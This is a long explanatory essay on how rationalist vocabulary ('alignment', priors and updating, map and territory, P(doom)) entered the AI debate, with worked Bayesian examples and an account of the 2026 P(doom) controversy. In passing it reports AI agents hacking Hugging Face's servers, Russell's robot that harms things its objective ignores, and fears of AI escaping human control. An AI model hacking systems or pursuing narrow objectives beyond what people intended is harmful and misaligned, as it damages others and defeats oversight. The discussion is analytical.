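# Rationalist Concepts and Vocabulary in the Debate about AI

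## The rationalist community and how its words reached the AI debate

The rationalist community is a network of bloggers and readers that formed from 2006 onwards, mostly online, around an interest in how people can reason better and what advanced artificial intelligence might do to humanity. It has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Over two decades its writers built up a large vocabulary, making up some words and bringing many others from statistics, economics or philosophy to a new audience. Parts of that vocabulary have spread well beyond the blogs, above all in arguments about AI. People now quote their P(doom), meaning their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They say they are "updating" when new evidence changes their minds, and they blame "Moloch" for races that none of the competitors wanted.

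### A short history

The community grew out of an older circle of people interested in superhuman AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on the subject, created a mailing list for them called SL4 and helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 message to February 2000 and the institute's founding to July of that year. The institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

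The same vocabulary covers AI and reasoning because Yudkowsky came to teach reasoning through his work on AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he found the people on the mailing list exasperating to argue with, withdrew to work on AI safety directly, and made less progress than he had hoped. He then set out to teach the reasoning skills he thought future AI safety researchers would need, writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 he moved his posts, which readers call the Sequences, to a new community site, LessWrong.

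Around 2013, many of LessWrong's best-known writers left for their own blogs. The most widely read was Slate Star Codex, launched in February 2013 by a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander, who has continued it as Astral Codex Ten since January 2021. LessWrong nearly died in 2015 and 2016, and a new team rebuilt it in 2017, according to the team's *A Brief History of LessWrong*. A companion site for technical work, the AI Alignment Forum, took its name in July 2018.

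The community had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, describes Overcoming Bias as part of FHI's outreach. Hanson was an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg writes that FHI also turned informal discussions among people worried about AI into journal papers. One example is the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a highly intelligent system need not have good goals.

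Four terms come up often in rationalist writing about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

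### How the words travelled

Some writers brought their vocabulary to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Paul Christiano, a prominent LessWrong contributor who was using the phrase "AI alignment" by 2016, joined OpenAI in 2017. A few years later OpenAI was advertising jobs on an Alignment team, and its researcher Jan Leike had the official title "alignment team lead". In *Rat Traps* (2024), a critical essay on rationalist writing, Sheon Han remarks in passing that close readers of the blogs could watch the present state of AI take shape, citing "the group of people who coalesced into Anthropic". Some people did belong to both the rationalist community and the labs, but the job titles don't show who brought the word "alignment" to OpenAI.

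Scholarly works also cited blog and forum posts directly. In his 2024 history, Sandberg credits Bostrom with a "parliamentary" model of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, in which the rival theories bargain like delegates. His source is a post on Overcoming Bias, which he cites along with a 2021 technical report that develops the model. Sandberg is an insider citing his own colleagues, so this example is weak evidence of how often outsiders cite such posts.

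Books reached far more people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. That November, MIRI observed in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* that Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's much-repeated warnings seemed to draw heavily on it. A couple of months later, nearly 200 public intellectuals answered the annual question of Edge.org, a website for science essays. The organisers had included both "Superintelligence" and "existential risks" in the prompt, as MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* records, and had credited the first to Bostrom. Podcasts also spread the vocabulary, on a smaller scale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, called its series the AI Alignment Podcast. After the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, the institute brought him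 on to discuss the dangers of AI with the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The words also spread through the press. In *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, published in April 2015, an interviewer for Quanta Magazine asked Russell what he meant by AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. He answered at length for readers who had never seen the phrase, and *Wired* reprinted the interview.

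### Coined or borrowed

How much credit rationalists deserve for a widely used term depends on whether they coined it or borrowed it. A coined term is one whose first known use is by a rationalist writer, while a borrowed term is one from elsewhere that rationalists made popular. Yudkowsky coined "Friendly AI" as an early name for a superintelligence that would be good for humanity. "Bayesian", which Han lists among the rationalist words that have spread to Silicon Valley, is borrowed, because statisticians used it long before rationalists did.

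People can adopt a word without the idea behind it, or absorb the idea without ever using the word. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute observed that leading AI labs and government agencies now pursue topics that were once confined to the margins of a philosophy department. If so, the ideas spread, but this doesn't show whether the vocabulary did.

A term's meaning may also have changed as it spread from the rationalist community to the AI debate. People often define a word one way and use it another, so to see whether a term has shifted, one has to look at what its users apply it to. Jacqueline Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that researchers tend to define AI safety as the effort to reduce harm from AI, but then treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field, although that work also aims to reduce harm from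 AI.

Evidence that a word passed from rationalists to someone else can be a dated use, a citation, or a speaker explaining the word to outsiders, as Russell did in 2015. Dates can disprove even sympathetic accounts. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* presents FHI as the source of the concept of existential risk, and Sandberg lists it first among the concepts he says FHI invented. But Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 paper, three years before he founded the institute.

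A resemblance between two uses of a word is not enough to show that one came from the other. In 1976 the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote about "aligning actions", the apologies, excuses and explanations people use to repair a mismatch between what they do and what their culture expects. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a linguist's post on Language Log, argues that one of their two senses of "alignment" is exactly the one now used about AI, but reports no sign that Yudkowsky took it from them. Without a citation or some other link, it is safest to conclude that the two groups chose the same ordinary metaphor independently.

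### A worked case: "alignment"

The story starts with the term "Friendly AI". In early writing for the Singularity Institute, quoted in the history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Yudkowsky took as his default scenario that the first AI able to rewrite itself would soon have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals. "Friendly" was a technical term for an AI with the right goals and had little to do with manners. A reader whose comment prompted the Language Log post recalls that the difference between the technical and everyday meanings confused people, and says this is why Yudkowsky switched to "aligned".

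Russell knew the older term, Friendly AI. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, mentions it and cites Yudkowsky. In an essay for Edge.org in November 2014, he warned that a machine's goals might not match "the values of the human race", and he used his own phrase, the value alignment problem, for the task of making them match.

Russell considered an AI system that maximises a utility function, a score its designer writes down to rank outcomes. Suppose the system can affect *n* things and the score depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. In looking for the highest score, the system will often push the remaining things to extreme values, because nothing in the score holds them back. If people care about one of those things, the result may be awful even though the system did just what the designer asked. In the Quanta Magazine interview,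 Russell gave the example of a household robot that finds the children hungry and the fridge empty, and cooks the cat because its score includes dinner but not the cat.

Accounts differ on whether MIRI got the word "alignment" from Russell. When a LessWrong user asked in October 2020 *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that, as he recalled, Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. He added that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014, and that its staff had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Another user in the thread reported asking Russell at an event, and said that Russell denied having coined the name of the problem.

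Both accounts can be true, since a person may recommend a word without having invented it. But one is a recollection of events six years earlier, and the other is a secondhand report of a conversation. Russell's essay is better evidence because it is a dated public text. It appeared in the same month as MIRI's switch, which is consistent with Bensinger's account but doesn't prove it.

An earlier use weakens everyone's claim to have coined the phrase "value alignment". Daniel Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, treated a person and a machine as a principal and an agent, economists' terms for someone who delegates a task and the one who carries it out. They asked under what conditions the person could trust a machine that does not share the person's values or way of seeing the problem. Russell asked a similar question twelve years later. No one has produced a citation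 or a recollection that ties the paper to Russell or to MIRI, so it shows only that the phrase already existed.

"Alignment" is therefore a borrowed term, which MIRI made the name of a whole field. Bensinger explained that MIRI dropped "value" on purpose, so that people would not mistake one part of the problem, teaching a machine what humans value, for the whole problem.

The fullest account of how the term "AI alignment" spread comes from davidad, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?*. Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016, though Christiano still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem. A newsletter took the name in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum in July. Wikipedia's editors renamed a section in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* followed that October. Russell meanwhile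 moved to other phrases, ending with "the control problem". Davidad concludes that nearly every present use of "AI alignment", including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, comes at least in part from MIRI. This is convincing for the forums and the newsletter but less so for everyone else, because Russell was explaining value alignment in the press in 2015, before most of these events.

The meaning of "alignment" also shifted. Yudkowsky defined AI alignment very broadly, as the study of how to build advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes in the real world. Christiano thought this definition hopeless because almost everyone who works on AI believes their work leads to good outcomes. He used the word more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, and later called this "intent alignment" to avoid confusion. In *Don't call it AI alignment*, a thread on the Effective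 Altruism Forum, one contributor defined the aim as systems that produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want", and admitted that this conflicts with Russell's usage.

Outsiders noticed early that AI people did not always mean the same thing by human values. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that when its author pressed AI people on whose values they meant, they usually said the user's. Russell had spoken of the human race.

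The difference affects what an AI assistant does when, for example, a landlord tells it to misstate the notice period in a letter to a tenant. An assistant aligned with its user's wishes writes the letter. One aligned with its maker's intentions writes it or refuses, depending on what the company decided. One aligned with human values in Russell's sense has to give weight to the tenant's interests.

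The labs' everyday sense of alignment is close to the second of these, a model that behaves as its makers intend. Much of the practical work is having people compare a model's answers and then training the model towards the ones they prefer. In this sense alignment is a matter of degree, and a chatbot can be well aligned while the question of what a superintelligence would do remains open. The labs took the word and the part of the idea that concerns intentions. Their definition no longer includes good outcomes for humanity, the whole point of Friendly AI, even where the people doing the work care about them.

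University teaching has begun to restore some of this. In *Value Alignment*, lectures for a Stanford winter course, Wanheng Hu (2026) defined the problem as designing AI agents that do "what we really want them to do", and distinguished what we intend, what we prefer and what would be in our best interest. The next lecture added a fourth possibility, that an aligned agent does what is morally right, because the first three considered only the user.

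## Map and territory, priors and updating

Most of the rationalists' words for reasoning were already in use in other fields. A Polish engineer wrote "the map is not the territory" in 1931, and rationalists use it to mean that a belief is a model of the world and can be wrong. "Prior" and "updating" came from statistics. A prior is a person's credence, or degree of belief, before seeing a piece of evidence. Updating means revising that credence with a formula called Bayes' rule.

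### Korzybski's dictum

Alfred Korzybski settled in the United States after the First World War and devised General Semantics, a system he hoped would make people saner by making them more careful with language. He lectured on it to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans on 28 December 1931. According to *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, a map historian's essay from Mapping as Process that includes a transcript, he built his argument on three cities. Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. A map that puts Dresden first and Paris in the middle has the wrong structure, and anyone who travels by it will waste effort or come to harm.

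Korzybski drew four propositions from this. A map may or may not share the structure of its territory. If it does, the relations on the map also hold in the territory. A map is not the territory. An ideal map would contain a map of itself, which would contain a map of that map, and so on without end, an idea he took from the philosopher Josiah Royce. He argued that languages have the same four features and that "words are not the things they represent".

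Alfred Korzybski wrote in *Science and Sanity* (1933) that a map is not the territory but that, "if correct, it has a similar structure to the territory", which makes it useful. People now usually quote only the first half of this sentence. In 1939 his populariser S. I. Hayakawa, an English professor, reduced Korzybski's propositions about maps to three and left out the one about structure. Later writers quoted Hayakawa's version under Korzybski's name.

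Some readers then took the shortened phrase in a more sceptical direction, including the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who gave an address on it at the Harvard Club in New York in 1970. He argued that a mapmaker looks at or measures the land and puts the results on paper, so the paper records only earlier representations and "the territory never gets in at all."

### What rationalists mean by it

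In *Skill: The Map is Not the Territory* (2012), Yudkowsky recalls reading A. E. van Vogt's Null-A science fiction stories when young and absorbing the slogan from their hero, Gilbert Gosseyn. Van Vogt seems to have learned General Semantics mainly from Hayakawa, so the version that reached Yudkowsky had probably already lost Korzybski's point about structure. Yudkowsky restored something like that point in his own use of the slogan.

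Yudkowsky claims that a belief is a model inside someone's head, and that features of the model need not be features of the world. Uncertainty is the plainest example. If a coin lies under a cup and a player can't tell which side is up, one side is still up. He writes that only beliefs can be probabilistic, "while reality itself is either one way or another".

Yudkowsky treats this as a practical skill. Suppose a driver hasn't reached the hotel on time but doesn't want to believe they are on the wrong road, because turning back would add 40 miles. The driver may or may not be lost, and may or may not believe it, which gives four cases. Stopping to ask for directions on the right road wastes five minutes. Continuing on the wrong road ends, in his example, with the rental car in the sea. Wishing doesn't change which road the car is on, so it is better to find out. When Yudkowsky gave green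 grass and a blue sky as examples of beliefs that hardly anyone doubts, one reader looked out of the window and reported brown grass and a grey sky.

Distinguishing the map from the territory is not relativism, the view that each person or culture has its own truth. In Yudkowsky's example, Sally and Anne hold different beliefs about a marble. Both beliefs feel true, but the marble is in only one state, so at most one of them is right. *The map is the territory*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, also takes Korzybski's phrase to presuppose an objective reality that exists before anyone represents it, and attacks the phrase for that reason. Bateson's version is harder to separate from relativism, since on his account nobody ever compares a map with the territory. In *Mini Blog Post 12*, the AI researcher Neel Nanda takes an intermediate position. He agrees that he only ever has the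 map, but thinks that with care he can infer a good deal about the territory from it.

The dictum is also broader than the "mind projection fallacy", a term coined by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) describes two forms of this error. People may mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, as when they explain storms by inventing a storm god. They may also mistake their own ignorance for a property of nature, as when they conclude that an event has no cause because nobody has found one. Jaynes argued that the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics involves the second mistake, but many physicists disagree.

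Someone who thinks sugar is a protein is wrong but hasn't committed the mind projection fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake a feature of the map for a feature of the territory, as when someone thinks sweetness is in the crystals and would be there even if no creature could taste it. The Alignment Forum's *Mind projection fallacy* uses sugar as its example. Yudkowsky adopted the idea, with full credit, in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008), and it connected his discussion of maps to his discussion of probability. If probabilities describe what a person knows, they belong to the map, and the remaining question is how to redraw the map when new information comes in.

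Business writers use the phrase for other purposes. *The map is not the territory* (2021), a post on Seth's Blog, treats the gap between map and territory as an advantage, giving the example of the London subway map, which is useful because it leaves out accurate geography. Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, uses J. C. Penney as an example of how a model that fits one place may fail in another. The retailer's new chief brought over what had worked at Apple and lost the department store's coupon-hunting customers. Korzybski's phrase circulated for decades before LessWrong existed, so an executive who quotes it may never have read a rationalist.

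### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance of being true for every nine of being false, which is a probability of 10%. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the credence after updating on the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

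Suppose a claim has prior odds of 1 to 9, and a piece of evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives updated odds of 3 to 9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, or 3 / (3 + 9) = 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 10 of 100 such claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, then it turns up for 6 true claims and 18 false ones, and 6 out of 24 is 25%. The evidence favours the claim, but the claim is still probably false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) teaches the formula with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result changes the odds that the patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about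 43%.

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. A second finding of the same strength raises the claim's odds from 3:9 to 9:9, or 50%, and a third raises them to 27:9, or 75%. Three newspapers that reprint one report count as one piece of evidence because they are not independent.

Many dramatic events justify only very small updates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander considers the fear that each new Western weapon sent to Ukraine might provoke Vladimir Putin to use a nuclear weapon. On one theory every delivery carries a 2% risk, and on the other it carries none. If a person starts with even odds and three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike, the probability of the risky theory falls only to 48.5%. People who then announce that the worriers were wrong have updated far too much.

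The rule and its vocabulary are older than the rationalist movement. In a 1990 paper, Jaynes uses "prior probability" in its technical sense and remarks that "updating appears automatically" in calculations of this kind. In his example, the chance of eight or more successes in ten trials might be 0.46 before the experiment begins. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight successes are impossible, and the 0.46 no longer matters to anyone who knows those results.

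### What a person can expect of their own updates

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. Yudkowsky used Spee's account in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) to introduce the updating rule that whenever seeing a piece of evidence would raise a credence, failing to see it must lower that credence.

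The constraint follows from the rules of probability in a couple of lines. Let H be the claim and E the evidence. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its chance of coming about, and it equals the prior. In the example above, the evidence has a 24% chance of appearing and a 76% chance of not appearing. The credence rises from 10% to 25% if it appears and drops to about 5.3% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, which is 10%.

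Yudkowsky coined the name "conservation of expected evidence" for an existing result, that the prior equals the expected posterior. LessWrong's reference page lists the rule's older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites Goldstein (1983) for the result.

People who reason correctly can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, but they can't expect their credence to end up higher or lower on average. Anyone who does expect that should change it now. The person at 10% in the example can predict with 76% confidence that their credence is about to fall. They are still reasoning correctly, because the likely small drop balances the unlikely large rise. The popular claim that people who can predict the direction of their next update haven't finished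 updating is therefore false if taken literally.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this correction in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written for people who grow more worried with each new AI model. He also shows that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. This is because a person's expected future credence should equal their current one, and someone at 1% who gave a 60% chance to reaching 2% would have an expected future credence of at least 1.2%.

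A sensible person can still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith's case is one where the danger depends on a likely but uncertain event happening first. Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of being approved and, if approved, a 10% chance of bursting. People downstream should put the risk of a flood at 8%. There is an 80% chance that their credence will rise to 10% when the dam is approved, and a 20% chance that it will fall to zero because the dam is rejected.

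### "I've updated" and "my priors"

In loose use, "I've updated" means "I changed my mind", and "my priors" means "my opinions". The strict senses carry more information. The size of a strict update depends on how much likelier the evidence is on one view than on the other, and the speaker is committed to moving the other way if the evidence fails to appear. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a LessWrong post that responds to Carlsmith, comes close to this standard with little arithmetic. It lists predictions about AI for the coming year and works out beforehand how to change views if the predictions fail.

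In the strict sense, a prior also belongs to a particular question and a particular stock of information. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky recalls that Jaynes thought probability was in the mind but did not conclude that people could choose whatever priors they liked. Jaynes held that each state of partial information had one correct prior. Other Bayesians allow more freedom, and American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* grants that different priors may lead to different results. If two people give a claim probabilities of 10% and 50%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, they will end at 25% and 75%. When they say "we have different priors", they have identified the source of their disagreement and can go on to ask what each of them knew beforehand. A person who says "my priors are against it" and means only "I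 doubt it" has not identified a source of disagreement.

Careful writers mix the two senses of "updating". After setting out the mathematics, Carlsmith describes trying one of the newest language models and writes that "my gut did a bunch of updating". He had expected such models, so his considered probabilities hardly needed to change, but it all felt more real to him. When he discussed the essay on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in June 2023, the episode was titled *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, which puts the loose meaning into plain English.

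Putting a number on a belief doesn't by itself make the reasoning rigorous. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2012 essay described the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament where participants estimated the probability that the UN's count of Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was 242,000 and growing by one or two thousand a day, yet some participants were still at 75%, and others had recently said 85% or 91%. The reader suspected that they were turning "sure, it's going to happen" into a biggish number without asking what would have to happen for the count to stop. Another participant replied that he had no idea what his current estimates were on quite a few questions.

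The evidence for how far this vocabulary has spread among lab leaders, investors and journalists is anecdotal. Han remarks that "Bayesian" reached Silicon Valley but names no first users and gives no counts. *A Field Guide to Silicon Valley's Most Invasive Memes* (Rohde, 2026) includes Goodhart's law and Schelling points but has no entry for priors or updating. This is weak evidence against a wide spread, since the list is one person's selection. Even a well-dated quotation from a chief executive would not show that the words came from rationalists, because the speaker could have learned them in a statistics course.

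### Does the method need a complete list of possibilities?

The main objection to Bayesian reasoning about the future is that it works only when people know what the possibilities are. Nate Soares makes this requirement explicit in *Odds form to probability form* (2016), a technical explainer. The odds form of Bayes' rule can compare any two hypotheses, but to get a probability, a person needs a set of hypotheses that don't overlap and that cover every case.

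Suppose an engineer has two explanations for a fault, A and B, and thinks them equally likely. A test result would have a 15% chance of occurring under A and a 5% chance under B. The result occurs, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of A, and the engineer concludes that A is 75% likely. But nobody had thought of a third explanation, C, which was as plausible as the others at the start and had a 60% chance of producing the result. Including C lowers the probability of A to about 19%. The engineer's arithmetic was correct, and A is still three times as likely as B.

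A claim and its denial together cover every possibility, but the likelihood ratio is hard to calculate. Estimating how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false requires averaging over all the ways it could be false, including those nobody has imagined. Leaving out a hypothesis amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise because updating multiplies the prior.

Jaynes accepted much of this. He ranked the ability to conceive the right hypothesis far above "mere mathematical skill". For example, a device that clicks apparently at random might be following a complicated but fixed rule. An experimenter who doesn't know the rule, he wrote, has almost no chance of finding it just by recording more clicks.

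An old joke about the French mathematician Laplace concerns the same weakness. His law of succession gives the chance that something which has happened *n* times out of *n* will happen again as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Applied to birthdays, it gives a ten-year-old an 11 in 12 chance of reaching the next one and a seventy-year-old a better chance, 71 in 72. *Bayesian Programming*, a text on probabilistic computing, answers that the law has to be combined with other knowledge, such as the fact that human life has an upper limit. This works for ages because everybody knows about that limit. With a new technology, people may not know which limit they have left out, and critics call this situation deep uncertainty.

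Bayesians can reply that stated credences can at least be scored, whatever their origin. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the credence and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose two people forecast ten events, one giving each event 90% and the other 99%, and nine of the ten happen. The second forecaster scores better on those nine events but has a worse average, 0.098 against 0.090, because the single miss adds so much to the total. Scoring also exposes people who consider too few possibilities, since events will surprise them more often than their credences imply. A claim that something "could well happen" is too vague to be scored this way.

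The reply is convincing for questions that come in large numbers and are settled quickly, but much less so for a single event decades away. A good record on refugee counts shows that a forecaster predicts refugee counts well, but the objection was about cases unlike any in the record. Jaynes would not have relied much on the reply either. He called performance over many cases a "lesser problem", because a procedure with the best possible average can still do badly in the case at hand.

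Many predictions by AI leaders are also hard to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links daily news to dated predictions by people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. One is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. On 10 October 2026 the site paired it with a study which found that coding agents increase the amount of code without increasing the amount of finished software. The study didn't measure AI's share of code, so it can't settle the prediction, and the site gave no grade. Someone would first have to decide whose code counts. Even then, unless Amodei had attached a probability, the prediction could only be graded right or wrong, and one such grade is very little evidence of how well his confidence matches events.

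## P(doom): the probability of AI catastrophe

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term first appeared on LessWrong in 2009, reached the newspapers in 2023, and caused alarm in Washington in September 2026. These estimates are very hard to score for accuracy because they concern a single event without precedent. The term is also ambiguous, since speakers differ on what counts as doom, what the deadline is, and whether to assume that AGI will be built.

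### From a LessWrong comment to the newspapers

The earliest known use of "P(doom)" is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. He used the term again in 2010 to mock the people who later made it famous. He argued that the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, had a financial reason to exaggerate the danger, and wrote that anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" should think twice about consulting "a DOOM-mongering organisation, that wants your dollars".

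It is unclear how the term spread from Tyler to others. One LessWrong reader who searched for later uses found none until late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a written discussion with MIRI. Shah, or someone he talked to, may have coined it independently, which would have been easy because the community already wrote probabilities this way. Many readers assumed that Yudkowsky had coined the term, but he dislikes it and has asked people to stop using it.

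Australia's ABC News gave a different origin in July 2023, describing P(doom) as a dark in-joke among AI researchers. Both accounts can be true, because Tyler's comments establish the date of the first known use, and researchers may have been using the term as an in-joke shortly before journalists heard it.

The press started using the term "p(doom)" after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, began to warn publicly about AI. In December 2023 Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that a "morbid new statistic" was sweeping Silicon Valley. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

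### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He told reporters that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value.

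Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Many people missed his qualification, reported by GDN Online, that the risk from existing models was low. He was worried about what the technology might become if it soon began to improve itself.

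Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the next day, and Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, counted over 150 million the day after that. Similar warnings had drawn far less attention. Hinton had left Google in 2023 warning that AI was becoming more dangerous, and he and Elon Musk had both put P(doom) at up to 20%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) thought the timing might explain the difference, since AI agents had recently hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also suspected that Hubinger's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" had helped.

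Axios offered a more general explanation, that insiders and the public interpret the same number differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Most people hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This plausibly explains the alarm, but not why earlier figures of the same size didn't cause any.

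Forlini complained that the warning left the public anxious and with no idea what to do. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport treated it almost as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which responded to Hubinger in particular. Others suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

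The companies responded within days. An Anthropic spokesperson said that it would keep testing its models for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the rest of the industry on the pace of releases, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board that week and wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to "permanently lose control of it".

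### The response in Congress

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026) collected their proposals in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had four working days left before the November elections.

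Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because its staff could learn about AI so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to.

Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. On 16 September he arranged a private briefing for senators with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week later he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty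 that Global News compares to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

Coxon's resignation may have added pressure for the bipartisan AI bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on, but it can't have been the bill's origin. LaCasse, of the privacy association IAPP, relayed a report that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. However, Whitford (2026) had already reported on 30 July that Klobuchar and Thune meant to advance such a bill straight after the August recess. Cruz also described the bill as dealing with "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor, whereas Coxon's main fear was of AI that improves itself beyond human control.

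In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach" to AI ahead of the listing. Moreno also called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

### What the number is a probability of

Two people can agree about the future of AI and still give very different values of P(doom) because they count different outcomes. Suppose both think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 40% chance that it takes permanent control but leaves people alive and comfortable. If one counts only extinction and the other also counts permanent loss of control, the first will say 5% and the second 45%. They may then argue about whether AI would kill everyone, even though they agree on how likely that is.

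An estimate of P(doom) can depend heavily on how doom is defined. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive for study can truthfully put the chance of extinction near zero. Existential risk covers more than extinction, so a future in which nobody dies early and everyone lives well could still count as doom if humanity had lost nearly all of what it might have achieved.

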